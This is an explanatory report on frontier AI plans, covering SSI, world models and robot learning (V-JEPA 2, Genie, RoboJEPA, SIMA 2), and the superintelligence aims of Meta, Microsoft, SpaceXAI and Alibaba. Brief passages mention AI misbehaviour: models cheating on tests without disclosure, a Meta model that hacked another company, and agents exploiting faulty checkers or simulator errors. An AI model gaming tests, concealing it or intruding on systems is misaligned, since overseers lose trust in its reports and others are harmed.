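Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's one goal is to build safe superintelligence. It originally said it would release nothing before achieving that, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, and Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb".

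Ilya Sutskever gave his clearest public explanation in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He argued that more data and computing power would still help but would be unlikely to bring another leap of the same kind, so the field was returning to research.

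Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours, does well, and goes on to have the better career. He compared models to the first student, except that they practise far more. He also described a model that fixes a bug and introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

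In the same interview, he described superintelligence as something like a very able 15-year-old who doesn't yet know any job but can learn all of them quickly. Such a system would do much of its learning after release, so continual learning is central to the plan. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build AI that learns as well as people do.

Progress on most measures has sped up in the year since then, which counts against his forecast about scaling. His complaint has held up better, since models still do worse on work that calls for judgment than on the kinds of tasks they practise.

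Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that SSI had raised $7 billion and employed more than 50 people, and that Nvidia was investing about $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) had reported SSI's chip deal with Nvidia in July. In two years SSI had published no research, and its website had long offered little more than a short mission statement and job openings.

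Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said that the company planned to release its first model in August. Rumours followed that the model could update its parameters while reading a document. Globes quotes a Toronto researcher who had tried an unnamed company's model and said it knew everything he had written in 15 years. A frozen model with good retrieval or a very long context could do the same, so his account isn't evidence of continual learning. As of early December, there is no sign that SSI has released the model, and the company has published nothing that would let outsiders check the rumours.

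## World models and robots

Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn mainly from experience. Such an agent would need a lot of experience, but a robot can practise only as fast as its arm can move, and it may break things. World models could replace some of that practice. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, especially in response to actions, so an agent can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one.

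Google DeepMind builds world models that generate interactive video. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers language models a dead end. He favours world models that make more abstract predictions, and left Meta to build these at his own company, AMI Labs.

### Planning by prediction

An agent can plan with a world model in a loop:

1. **Propose.** A program generates many possible sequences of actions.
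2. **Predict.** The world model estimates where each sequence would lead.
3. **Choose.** The program picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. **Act.** The robot carries out only the first action.
5. **Repeat.** The cameras record the new situation, and the program plans again from there.

Replanning after every action limits the harm from a wrong prediction. The number of possible plans is a harder problem. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans.

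Many systems therefore use a shortcut called the cross-entropy method. Suppose a gripper has to move 8 cm to the right. The program proposes moves of −5, −1, 2, 6 and 9 cm, and the world model predicts that they would leave the gripper 13, 9, 6, 2 and 1 cm from its goal. The program keeps the best two, 6 and 9 cm, and picks its next proposals from around their average, 7.5 cm. After a few rounds the proposals cluster near a good move. Real robots search over several numbers at once, such as the gripper's position, its angle and how far it is open.

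### Predicting every frame

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a scene one frame at a time. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a system that turns a text prompt into a world a user can explore at 24 frames per second. The model computes each frame from the prompt, the earlier frames and the user's latest action. If the user turns away from a building and comes back a minute later, the same trees should still stand beside it, so the model has to draw on frames from about 1,440 steps earlier. Errors in one frame also carry over into the next, which makes frame-by-frame generation harder than generating a whole video at once.

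Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Gemini models plan the events and check the frames. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, objects can still drift or change, scenes with several independent characters remain difficult, and a session lasts only a few minutes. A robot could practise a short task in such a world, such as picking up a cup, but not an afternoon of housework.

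### Predicting an abstract representation

A model that generates video has to draw every leaf on a tree, although nobody can predict how each leaf will move and a robot rarely needs to know. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, avoids this by predicting a representation, a set of numbers that summarizes the scene. Ideally, the representation records that a ball is rolling to the left and leaves out the exact texture of the grass.

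V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learns by filling in gaps. The training program hides patches of a video. An encoder E converts the visible part, x, into a representation, and a predictor P estimates the representation of the hidden patches. The loss is

loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁.

Here y is the complete video, Δ marks where the hidden patches are, and Ē is a second encoder whose outputs are the correct answers. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, which the program computes only for the hidden patches. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, meaning that training doesn't adjust Ē to reduce the loss.

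Without that precaution, both encoders could turn every video into the same list of zeros. The predictor could then always predict zeros, and the loss would be 0 even though the model had learned nothing. Researchers call this representation collapse. A model that predicts pixels or words doesn't face the same risk, because its correct answers come from the data.

V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse by combining the stop-gradient with a slowly changing second encoder. After each training step, the program updates the parameters θ̄ of Ē using the parameters θ of E:

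θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ.

If m is 0.999, Ē moves a thousandth of the way towards E at each step. The predictor therefore has to match answers that already differ between videos, and training has no direct way to make those answers easier. This works well in practice, but the all-zeros solution still has a loss of 0, so the method doesn't rule out collapse mathematically. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) cites an alternative called LeJEPA, which pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped spread and would therefore penalize a constant answer, which has no spread.

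V-JEPA 2 also predicts a single outcome, even when several are possible. If a cup on the edge of a table might fall or stay put, a single prediction can't represent both possibilities. *VJEPA* (2026), which describes a different model despite the similar name, proposes learning a probability distribution over future representations instead.

PAN 2, an open-source model released in November 2026 by a university institute in Abu Dhabi, combines the two designs. It first predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). People can then check the prediction against what happened.

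### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. Such video shows what happens but not which commands caused it, so they then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each example included a record of the gripper's movements. Nobody labelled the tasks or marked which attempts had succeeded.

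The team tested the model on arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. A person supplied a photo of the desired result, and the program searched for actions whose predicted representation came closest to that of the photo. For comparison, the team tested Octo, a model that had learned to imitate more than a million robot demonstrations and had further training on the same kind of arm. Each figure below combines ten attempts in each lab:

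| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With 20 attempts per task, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. This may explain why V-JEPA 2 seems better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one. Its advantage over Octo on most tasks is too large to be due to chance.

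Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating world model. Planning each action with Cosmos took four minutes, and the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and evaluated ten times as many proposals, making it about 150 times faster per proposal. This is good evidence that abstract prediction is useful for planning, although newer video models may be faster.

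For the pick-and-place tasks, however, people also supplied two photos of intermediate steps, so the program didn't have to work out that it must grasp the cup before moving it. The researchers tried several camera positions until they found one that worked. The robot's pace of 16 seconds per action is far too slow for most practical work.

### Robot models that imitate people

Most general-purpose robot models don't search through predicted outcomes. They are vision-language-action models, which start from a model that already handles images and text and learn to output movements as well. A typical one works like this:

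1. The model converts camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into tokens.
2. The network processes them together, using what it learned from text and images on the internet to identify the cup and the sink.
3. An output stage produces a short series of movements.
4. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images and repeats the process.

Some models, such as π0-FAST from the company Physical Intelligence, write movements as tokens, much as a language model writes words. Others use flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise ε:

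x = τa + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network sees x, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. If a person moved the gripper 4 cm and the noise is 1 cm, the right direction is +3. In use, the model starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps, so ten steps of 0.3 would take it from 1 to 4. This method copes well when people do the same task in different ways. Averaging a demonstration that goes left around a vase with one that goes right would send the gripper into the vase.

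Imitation is fast, but its results depend heavily on the demonstrations. *VLA-JEPA* (February 2026) tested this with a real robot arm picking fruit. It reports that when a grasp failed, Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 didn't open the gripper and try again, because their training data contained no second attempts. A model that had also learned from videos of people did try again, but in ten trials it picked up a banana only about half the time, the same as π0.5.

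### What a larger world model can do

Meta's main follow-up to V-JEPA 2 appeared in October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, more than a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2 had. The data covers 12 kinds of robot. The researchers tested the models on a real arm alongside π0-FAST and π0.5, without training any of them for the specific tasks:

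| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photo | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photo | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

RoboJEPA did better than the π models on the simpler tasks and worse on the hardest one. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the π models struggled with lifting because verbs such as "lift" are rare in the demonstrations used to adapt them to this kind of arm. They warn against using the comparison to rank the models, since a photo and a sentence give a robot different information. RoboJEPA's 27% also doesn't mean that it is worse than V-JEPA 2, because RoboJEPA received only a photo of the final result and had to work out the intermediate steps.

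The more important result for developers' plans is that world models seem to have scaling laws, as language models do. RoboJEPA's prediction error followed

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is training compute, E is a floor that more compute can't get below, and the other letters are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. In simulation, skills appeared in a consistent order. Models could steer the arm after about 10²⁰ training operations, move while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰, and get around an obstacle somewhere between 10²¹ and 10²². Pushing an object towards a target took about 10²².

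But the largest models are already close to the floor, so making them bigger won't improve them much without more varied data. Training them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two did lower the floor. Robot data is expensive to collect, whereas language models could learn from text on the internet. This may be the main reason robots have improved more slowly than chatbots.

Other researchers are adding what RoboJEPA lacks. *JEPA Dots* (2026) lets a person give instructions in words. Its model has about 39 million parameters and succeeded in 84.9% of simulated tasks, though the rate fell to 64.8% on a set of longer tasks. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) generates actions directly from V-JEPA's representations, without a search. In simulation, it put a can in a drawer and closed the drawer 86% of the time, compared with 13% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.6. On a task that the benchmark labels as novel, moving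 an object from a cutting board to a pan, V-JEPA Policy succeeded 70% of the time and GR00T N1.6 succeeded 69% of the time.

All of these tests are far easier than having a robot walk into an unfamiliar home and tidy it. RoboJEPA worked in kitchens it had not been trained on, but these were simulated and the task was to move the arm to a given position. The real-world tests used single arms handling a few objects.

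### Practising in generated worlds

Generated worlds could give robots the practice they lack. Google DeepMind has tried this with SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games using only the images on the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini, and trained it on recordings of people playing, with added examples of reasoning and dialogue. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. In games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as human players.

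The team then let SIMA 2 practise without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts and repeated the process. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that it hadn't trained on, it initially passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed them all.

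The same method worked in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly every task, often by 25 points or more. The team then tested it in natural scenes it hadn't practised in, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom, and its scores rose on most of those too.

This shows that skills can transfer from one kind of generated world to another, but most of the tasks involved navigation, and a Gemini model scored them. The SIMA Team hopes, but has not shown, that such skills will transfer to physical robots. That would be a much harder test, because pressing a key to walk forward requires none of the balance or grip that a robot needs. An agent could also learn to rely on errors in a generated world's physics, much as models learn to exploit a faulty checker.

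Google DeepMind has begun using Genie 4 with its robotics models. In one demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a step-by-step plan for a robot, and Genie 4 simulated it. Google DeepMind gives no success rates for a real robot that trained this way. Waymo, Google's sister company, adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

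### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun thinks developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are scaling up the wrong kind of system. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence…* (2026), he said in a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026 that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He therefore also rejected calls to slow down frontier AI that were based on fear of losing control of it.

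One of LeCun's arguments is that text leaves out most of what a small child knows about objects and movement. In talks over several years, he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. But much of this visual data is repetitive, so bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns from it. People born blind receive none of this data and still learn to reason.

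He has also argued that errors add up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. This calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often do, and they have used very long chains of thought to prove open conjectures. Errors also accumulate in world models. Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's predictions became less accurate the further ahead it predicted.

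LeCun's strongest argument is that planning in the physical world requires predicting what actions will do, and language models don't train for that directly. Google DeepMind's tests support him. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of SIMA 2's tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite careful prompting. The SIMA Team concluded that the ability to act in a 3D world doesn't emerge from current pretraining on text and images. V-JEPA 2's results with 62 hours of robot video also suggest that a model can learn a lot about physical movement by watching.

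The opposing view is that large models already contain a good deal of usable knowledge about the world and need only some extra training to act on it. SIMA 2 is evidence for this too. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, a game it had never trained on, while its predecessor, which wasn't built on Gemini, managed two. The two agents differ in other ways, so Gemini may not account for all of the improvement. Learning to act also lowered SIMA 2's scores on tests of mathematics and science to 15% to 20% below those of the original Gemini model, a mild case of catastrophic forgetting.

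The evidence supports the claim that predicting text and images isn't enough to produce a capable robot, which is weaker than LeCun's claim. It doesn't show that language models are a dead end, since Gemini became a competent player after further training. Many systems now combine language models with world models. Genie 4 uses Gemini to plan events, and Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. Hassabis expects AGI to need large models and possibly more.

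### AMI Labs and World Labs

AMI Labs, where LeCun is executive chairman, plans to build world models based on JEPA. Pascale Fung, also of AMI Labs, argues that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate video, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026). The company has given few other details. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was still researching and building, and that he gave no product plans or timetable. So the best public evidence for its approach still comes from Meta.

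World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, already has a product called Marble, a model that creates 3D environments people can explore. It could be used in games, visual effects and robotics. The company's goal is "spatial intelligence", the ability to understand a place and predict what will happen in it. The chipmaker AMD recently bought World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to The Indian Express.

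## Superintelligence as Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI describe it

Meta, the company LeCun left, is still scaling up the kind of model he considers a dead end. It wants to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". Microsoft is working towards a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits, and SpaceXAI wants AI to help people understand the universe. These goals mostly express values, so it would be hard to show that a company had failed to meet them. Each company also has product plans and has made a few statements with a number or date that outsiders can check.

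### Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta's aim in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025. He described an AI that knows its user well and helps with that person's own goals, often through glasses that see and hear what the user sees and hears. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". The contrast is weaker now that OpenAI also promises a personal AGI and rejects automating everything.

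In August 2026, Zuckerberg followed with a much longer letter, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that superintelligence will contribute more through invention than through automation. Part of his reasoning is that computing power is finite, so using it to automate an existing job leaves less for invention. If inventions are worth more, the computing power will go to them. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* gives a counterexample from Meta's own business, an automated advertising system that does work media buyers used to do and brings in more than $75 billion a year. Falling prices also weaken the argument, because once automating a job costs much less than the wage, companies will do it even if inventions pay better.

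Zuckerberg's safety argument relies on a balance of power. He says courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. PPC Land objects that he leaves out the case where everyone has access but some people have much more. Meta's plan makes that case likely, because it would offer a free version to billions of people and auction extra computing power. Zuckerberg says the auction would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but bids also depend on wealth. A trader who would pay $1,000 for an hour of computing would outbid a patient who could pay only $50 to research a rare disease.

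Zuckerberg also rejects aligning AI with one set of values, because people's values conflict. Meta wants each agent to share its user's goals. He argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This doesn't follow, since users can judge only what they see, and models have cheated on tests without disclosing it. An agent that faithfully served a malicious user would also be dangerous. Zuckerberg expects other people's agents to defend against it, which is plausible for software that defenders can patch but much less so for a new pathogen. He is less certain about biological risks and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge, but Meta could not recall model weights that people had already downloaded.

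Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the letter appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Zuckerberg nevertheless told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

### Meta's changing position on open weights

In 2024 Zuckerberg made a broad case for open-source AI, and Meta released the weights of its Llama models. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted that case with Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, which said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In April 2026, Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, without its weights. The August letter then promised to resume releasing "some open source models soon", but did not specify a model,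 date or licence.

Meta released Muse Spark Open about nine weeks later, on 15 October. The licence has limited commercial terms, though many developers can use the model for free. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model met the safety thresholds in the company's scaling framework. It has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token.

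This design lets the model run on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, though few people own two such machines. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 816 gigabytes. The computers have to read about 42 gigabytes of parameters for each token, and each can read 1.2 terabytes a second. If they take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person.

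Three days earlier Meta had released its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept their weights private. So Meta now gives away a smaller model and sells access to its best ones. This is a reasonable compromise between Zuckerberg's 2024 and 2025 positions, but it leaves Meta with more control over the most capable systems than the phrase "balance of power" suggests.

### What Meta has built and what comes next

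Muse Wonder brought Meta close to the leading AI developers. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Meta also tested how well post-training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. It compared Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks like those it had focused on in post-training and on tasks it had not targeted, with different amounts of test-time compute. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the familiar ones would predict, based on the trend for Muse Spark. Meta attributes this to the larger and stronger base model. If that is right, pretraining still matters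 a lot for a personal agent, because post-training can't cover every task a user might request. But the comparison covers only two models, and Meta chose both sets of tasks.

The models' "Active Memory" carries information between conversations and retrieves what is relevant. That description fits notes stored outside the model better than continual learning, which would change the model's parameters. Alexandr Wang, who leads the lab, told Bloomberg that it had begun work on "larger and more scaled models" and on cheaper, specialised versions of Muse Wonder, but he gave no dates or sizes (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*).

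Meta's product plan centres on Muse, a personal agent it launched in the US and Canada on 8 September 2026. Muse had more than 10 million users by late October, about a quarter of whom used it daily. People used it mostly for shopping, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the purchases it arranges. The fee would give Meta a reason to have Muse encourage purchases, which could conflict with the promise to serve only the user's goals.

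Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was building the capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years and aimed to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Going from 10 million users to a billion at a tenth of the cost per user would still multiply the total cost by ten. Meta's capital spending for 2026 is already $135 billion to $145 billion, and its free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

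The efficiency target is Meta's most specific commitment and is due in October 2027, but outsiders can't check it unless Meta publishes its costs. The number of users is easier to verify, but a billion people could use Muse for shopping without having a superintelligence, and Meta has no test for when an agent becomes one.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team on 6 November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes systems that focus on particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have real limits on their autonomy. He argues that if an AI could improve itself without end, every developer would have to keep containing and aligning it forever, and he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that. He concludes that a set of narrower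 systems should give people most of the benefits at less risk.

Microsoft accepts that this may make its systems somewhat less capable, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). Suleyman also acknowledges that developers with fewer scruples might move faster. He calls for coordination between companies and governments but doesn't say what Microsoft would do if it fell behind.

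Technically, "limited" could mean at least three things:

- **Limited knowledge.** A model trained only on protein structures can't write malware. But a model that diagnoses patients has to understand ordinary language and read research, and the training that teaches this also teaches much else.
- **Limited permissions.** A program around the model could restrict its tools, stop it after an hour or require a doctor's approval before it orders a test. The model would keep all its abilities, and anyone in charge of the program could loosen the restrictions.
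- **No self-improvement.** The company could bar a model from changing its own parameters or training its successor. This would address Suleyman's main worry directly, but it would also mean giving up much of the automated research that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on.

Suleyman doesn't choose among these in his essay or set a threshold for any of them. A testable version might limit how long an agent can act without approval, or cap a medical model's score on a hacking test.

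His main example is MAI-DxO, a system for medical diagnosis. It solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's paper on the system, explains that the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, so the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital. MAI-DxO is a specialised program that makes a language model play a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other. The model itself doesn't have to be specialised, and MAI-DxO got its best result with OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model.

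Microsoft's own models don't clearly show the limit either. MAI-1-preview, which it introduced in August 2025, was a general chat model. The first application in Suleyman's essay is an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and feel supported, which would span many domains. The other two are medicine and clean energy. Suleyman predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040. That prediction is easy to check, but whether it comes true depends on far more than Microsoft.

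Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI have also limited its AI work, separately from any limits it chose for safety. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, the deal in force when Suleyman joined in March 2024 restricted what he could do there. A new agreement in October 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before an expert panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, a cap on computing power would apply. This cap is a more measurable limit than any in the humanist essay, though the companies didn't publish the figure. They said it was well above what the leading models of the time had used.

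### SpaceXAI and the universe

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. He also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that an AI that was as curious as possible would want to keep humanity around because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak guarantee because an AI might study people without caring about their welfare, just as biologists find mice interesting and keep them in cages. No one knows how to make sure that training produces the right kind of curiosity, either. A new and correct theory of physics would count as progress towards the goal, but Musk has set no standard for reaching it.

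SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The company's plans for models and computing are more concrete than its mission. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4. The parameter count is weak evidence of Grok 5's ability, since a model may use only a small share of its parameters for each token.

Musk's target for computing power is easier to test. In July 2025 he said xAI aimed to have the equivalent of 50 million Nvidia H100 chips running within five years, about 200 times as many chips as it was using then. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, 50 million H100s would need 70 gigawatts. Musk expected newer chips to use much less power. If they were four times as efficient, the total would be 17.5 gigawatts, more than half the capacity OpenAI had committed to by October 2025.

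### Data centres in orbit

Musk wants to put much of this computing power in space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk estimated that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI. He said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts annually.

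The first argument for this is that solar panels produce more power in orbit. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre, and a satellite in the right orbit is almost never in the dark. Panels that are 22% efficient would produce about 300 watts per square metre around the clock. The same panels at a sunny site on the ground would average about 55 watts, because of night, weather and the angle of the sun. Satellites also need no land or grid connection and don't provoke opposition from neighbours.

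Cooling is harder than it sounds. Space is cold, but there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator that emits from both sides gets rid of

P/A = 2εσT⁴

watts per square metre. T is its temperature in kelvin, ε is how well its surface emits heat (0.9 for a good coating), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 60 °C, or 333 K, this comes to about 1,250 watts per square metre. At 20 °C it is only about 750, so designers would like to run the equipment hot, although chips tend to fail sooner when they do.

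One gigawatt of computing in orbit would need roughly the following:

| Requirement | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 22% efficient, in constant sunlight | 3.3 km² |
| Radiators | 60 °C, emitting from both sides | 0.8 km² |
| Mass | Musk's 100 kilowatts per tonne | 10,000 tonnes |
| Rocket flights | 100 tonnes each | 100 |

The radiators would have to be somewhat larger because they would also absorb heat from the sun and the Earth. The main cooling system of the International Space Station removes about 70 kilowatts, so removing a gigawatt would take about 14,000 such systems. The cooling load looks manageable if it is spread over 10,000 satellites, each with about 80 square metres of radiator and 330 square metres of solar panels. Cooling adds weight and cost, but no law of physics prevents it.

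Mass is a more serious obstacle. One of Nvidia's 72-chip server racks from 2025 draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs nearly 1.4 tonnes, so it misses Musk's ratio even without panels, radiators or shielding. Engineers could remove a lot of metal from a rack that doesn't have to stand on a floor, but everything else would have to be very light. Launching a million tonnes a year would also take 10,000 flights of 100 tonnes each, or about 27 a day.

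Whether the idea is profitable depends largely on launch prices. On the ground, a gigawatt of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2.6 billion over five years, a plausible working life for AI chips. Launching 10,000 tonnes at $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the list price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, would cost $15 billion. Electricity savings alone would cover the launch only if it cost about $260 per kilogram or less. Google estimated in Project Suncatcher, its November 2025 research plan for AI satellites, that prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Companies might pay more to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, so orbit could become attractive before it was cheaper. But solar power wouldn't reduce the cost of the chips, which are the largest expense in either place.

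Orbit also suits running models better than training them. A single satellite can answer users' questions, but training a frontier model requires huge numbers of chips to exchange data constantly. Google's design would connect 81 satellites by laser, all flying within a kilometre of the formation's centre. Radiation may be less of a problem than engineers feared, since memory in Google's AI chips began to show irregularities only at nearly three times the dose expected over five years. Repairs are a bigger concern. Data centre technicians replace failed parts every day, but a satellite operator would have to launch spares or accept a steady loss of capacity.

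Musk's estimate gives a date between February 2028 and February 2029. To confirm it, SpaceXAI would have to deliver computing power from orbit by then more cheaply than from a new data centre on the ground, including the cost of launches, failed chips and replacement satellites. Launching a few AI satellites would not be enough.

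## Chinese developers' plans and the search for cheaper models

US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, so their plans depend more than American companies' plans on using limited computing power efficiently. Some are just as ambitious as the American plans. For example, Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, wants to build superintelligence.

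### Alibaba's three stages

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described the route at the company's conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. It has three stages:

1. Intelligence emerges as AI learns what people know.
2. AI acts autonomously, using tools and writing programs to assist people.
3. AI improves itself and surpasses people across the board.

Wu put the industry in the second stage, according to GMT8 Press' *The path to the ultimate goal of super artificial intelligence* (2025). Wu presents the third stage, which comes close to full recursive self-improvement, as the goal.

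Zhang (2025) reported in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* that in November 2025 Wu called the second stage AGI and said the industry was entering it. A year later AGI was still Alibaba's primary goal, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Both statements can be true if AGI is a long stage that begins with useful agents, but then reaching it means little. In Wu's most concrete description, in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, AGI would free people from 80% of routine work and superintelligence would produce "super scientists".

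Wu has given dates for the data centres but not for the stages. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years and to add more later. It now aims to have 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. At the $47 billion per gigawatt implied by OpenAI's 2025 commitments, that would cost about $940 billion, or 18 times the three-year budget. Building in China is probably cheaper, and Alibaba already has some of the capacity, but the target still requires far more money than it had announced.

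### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and the government want

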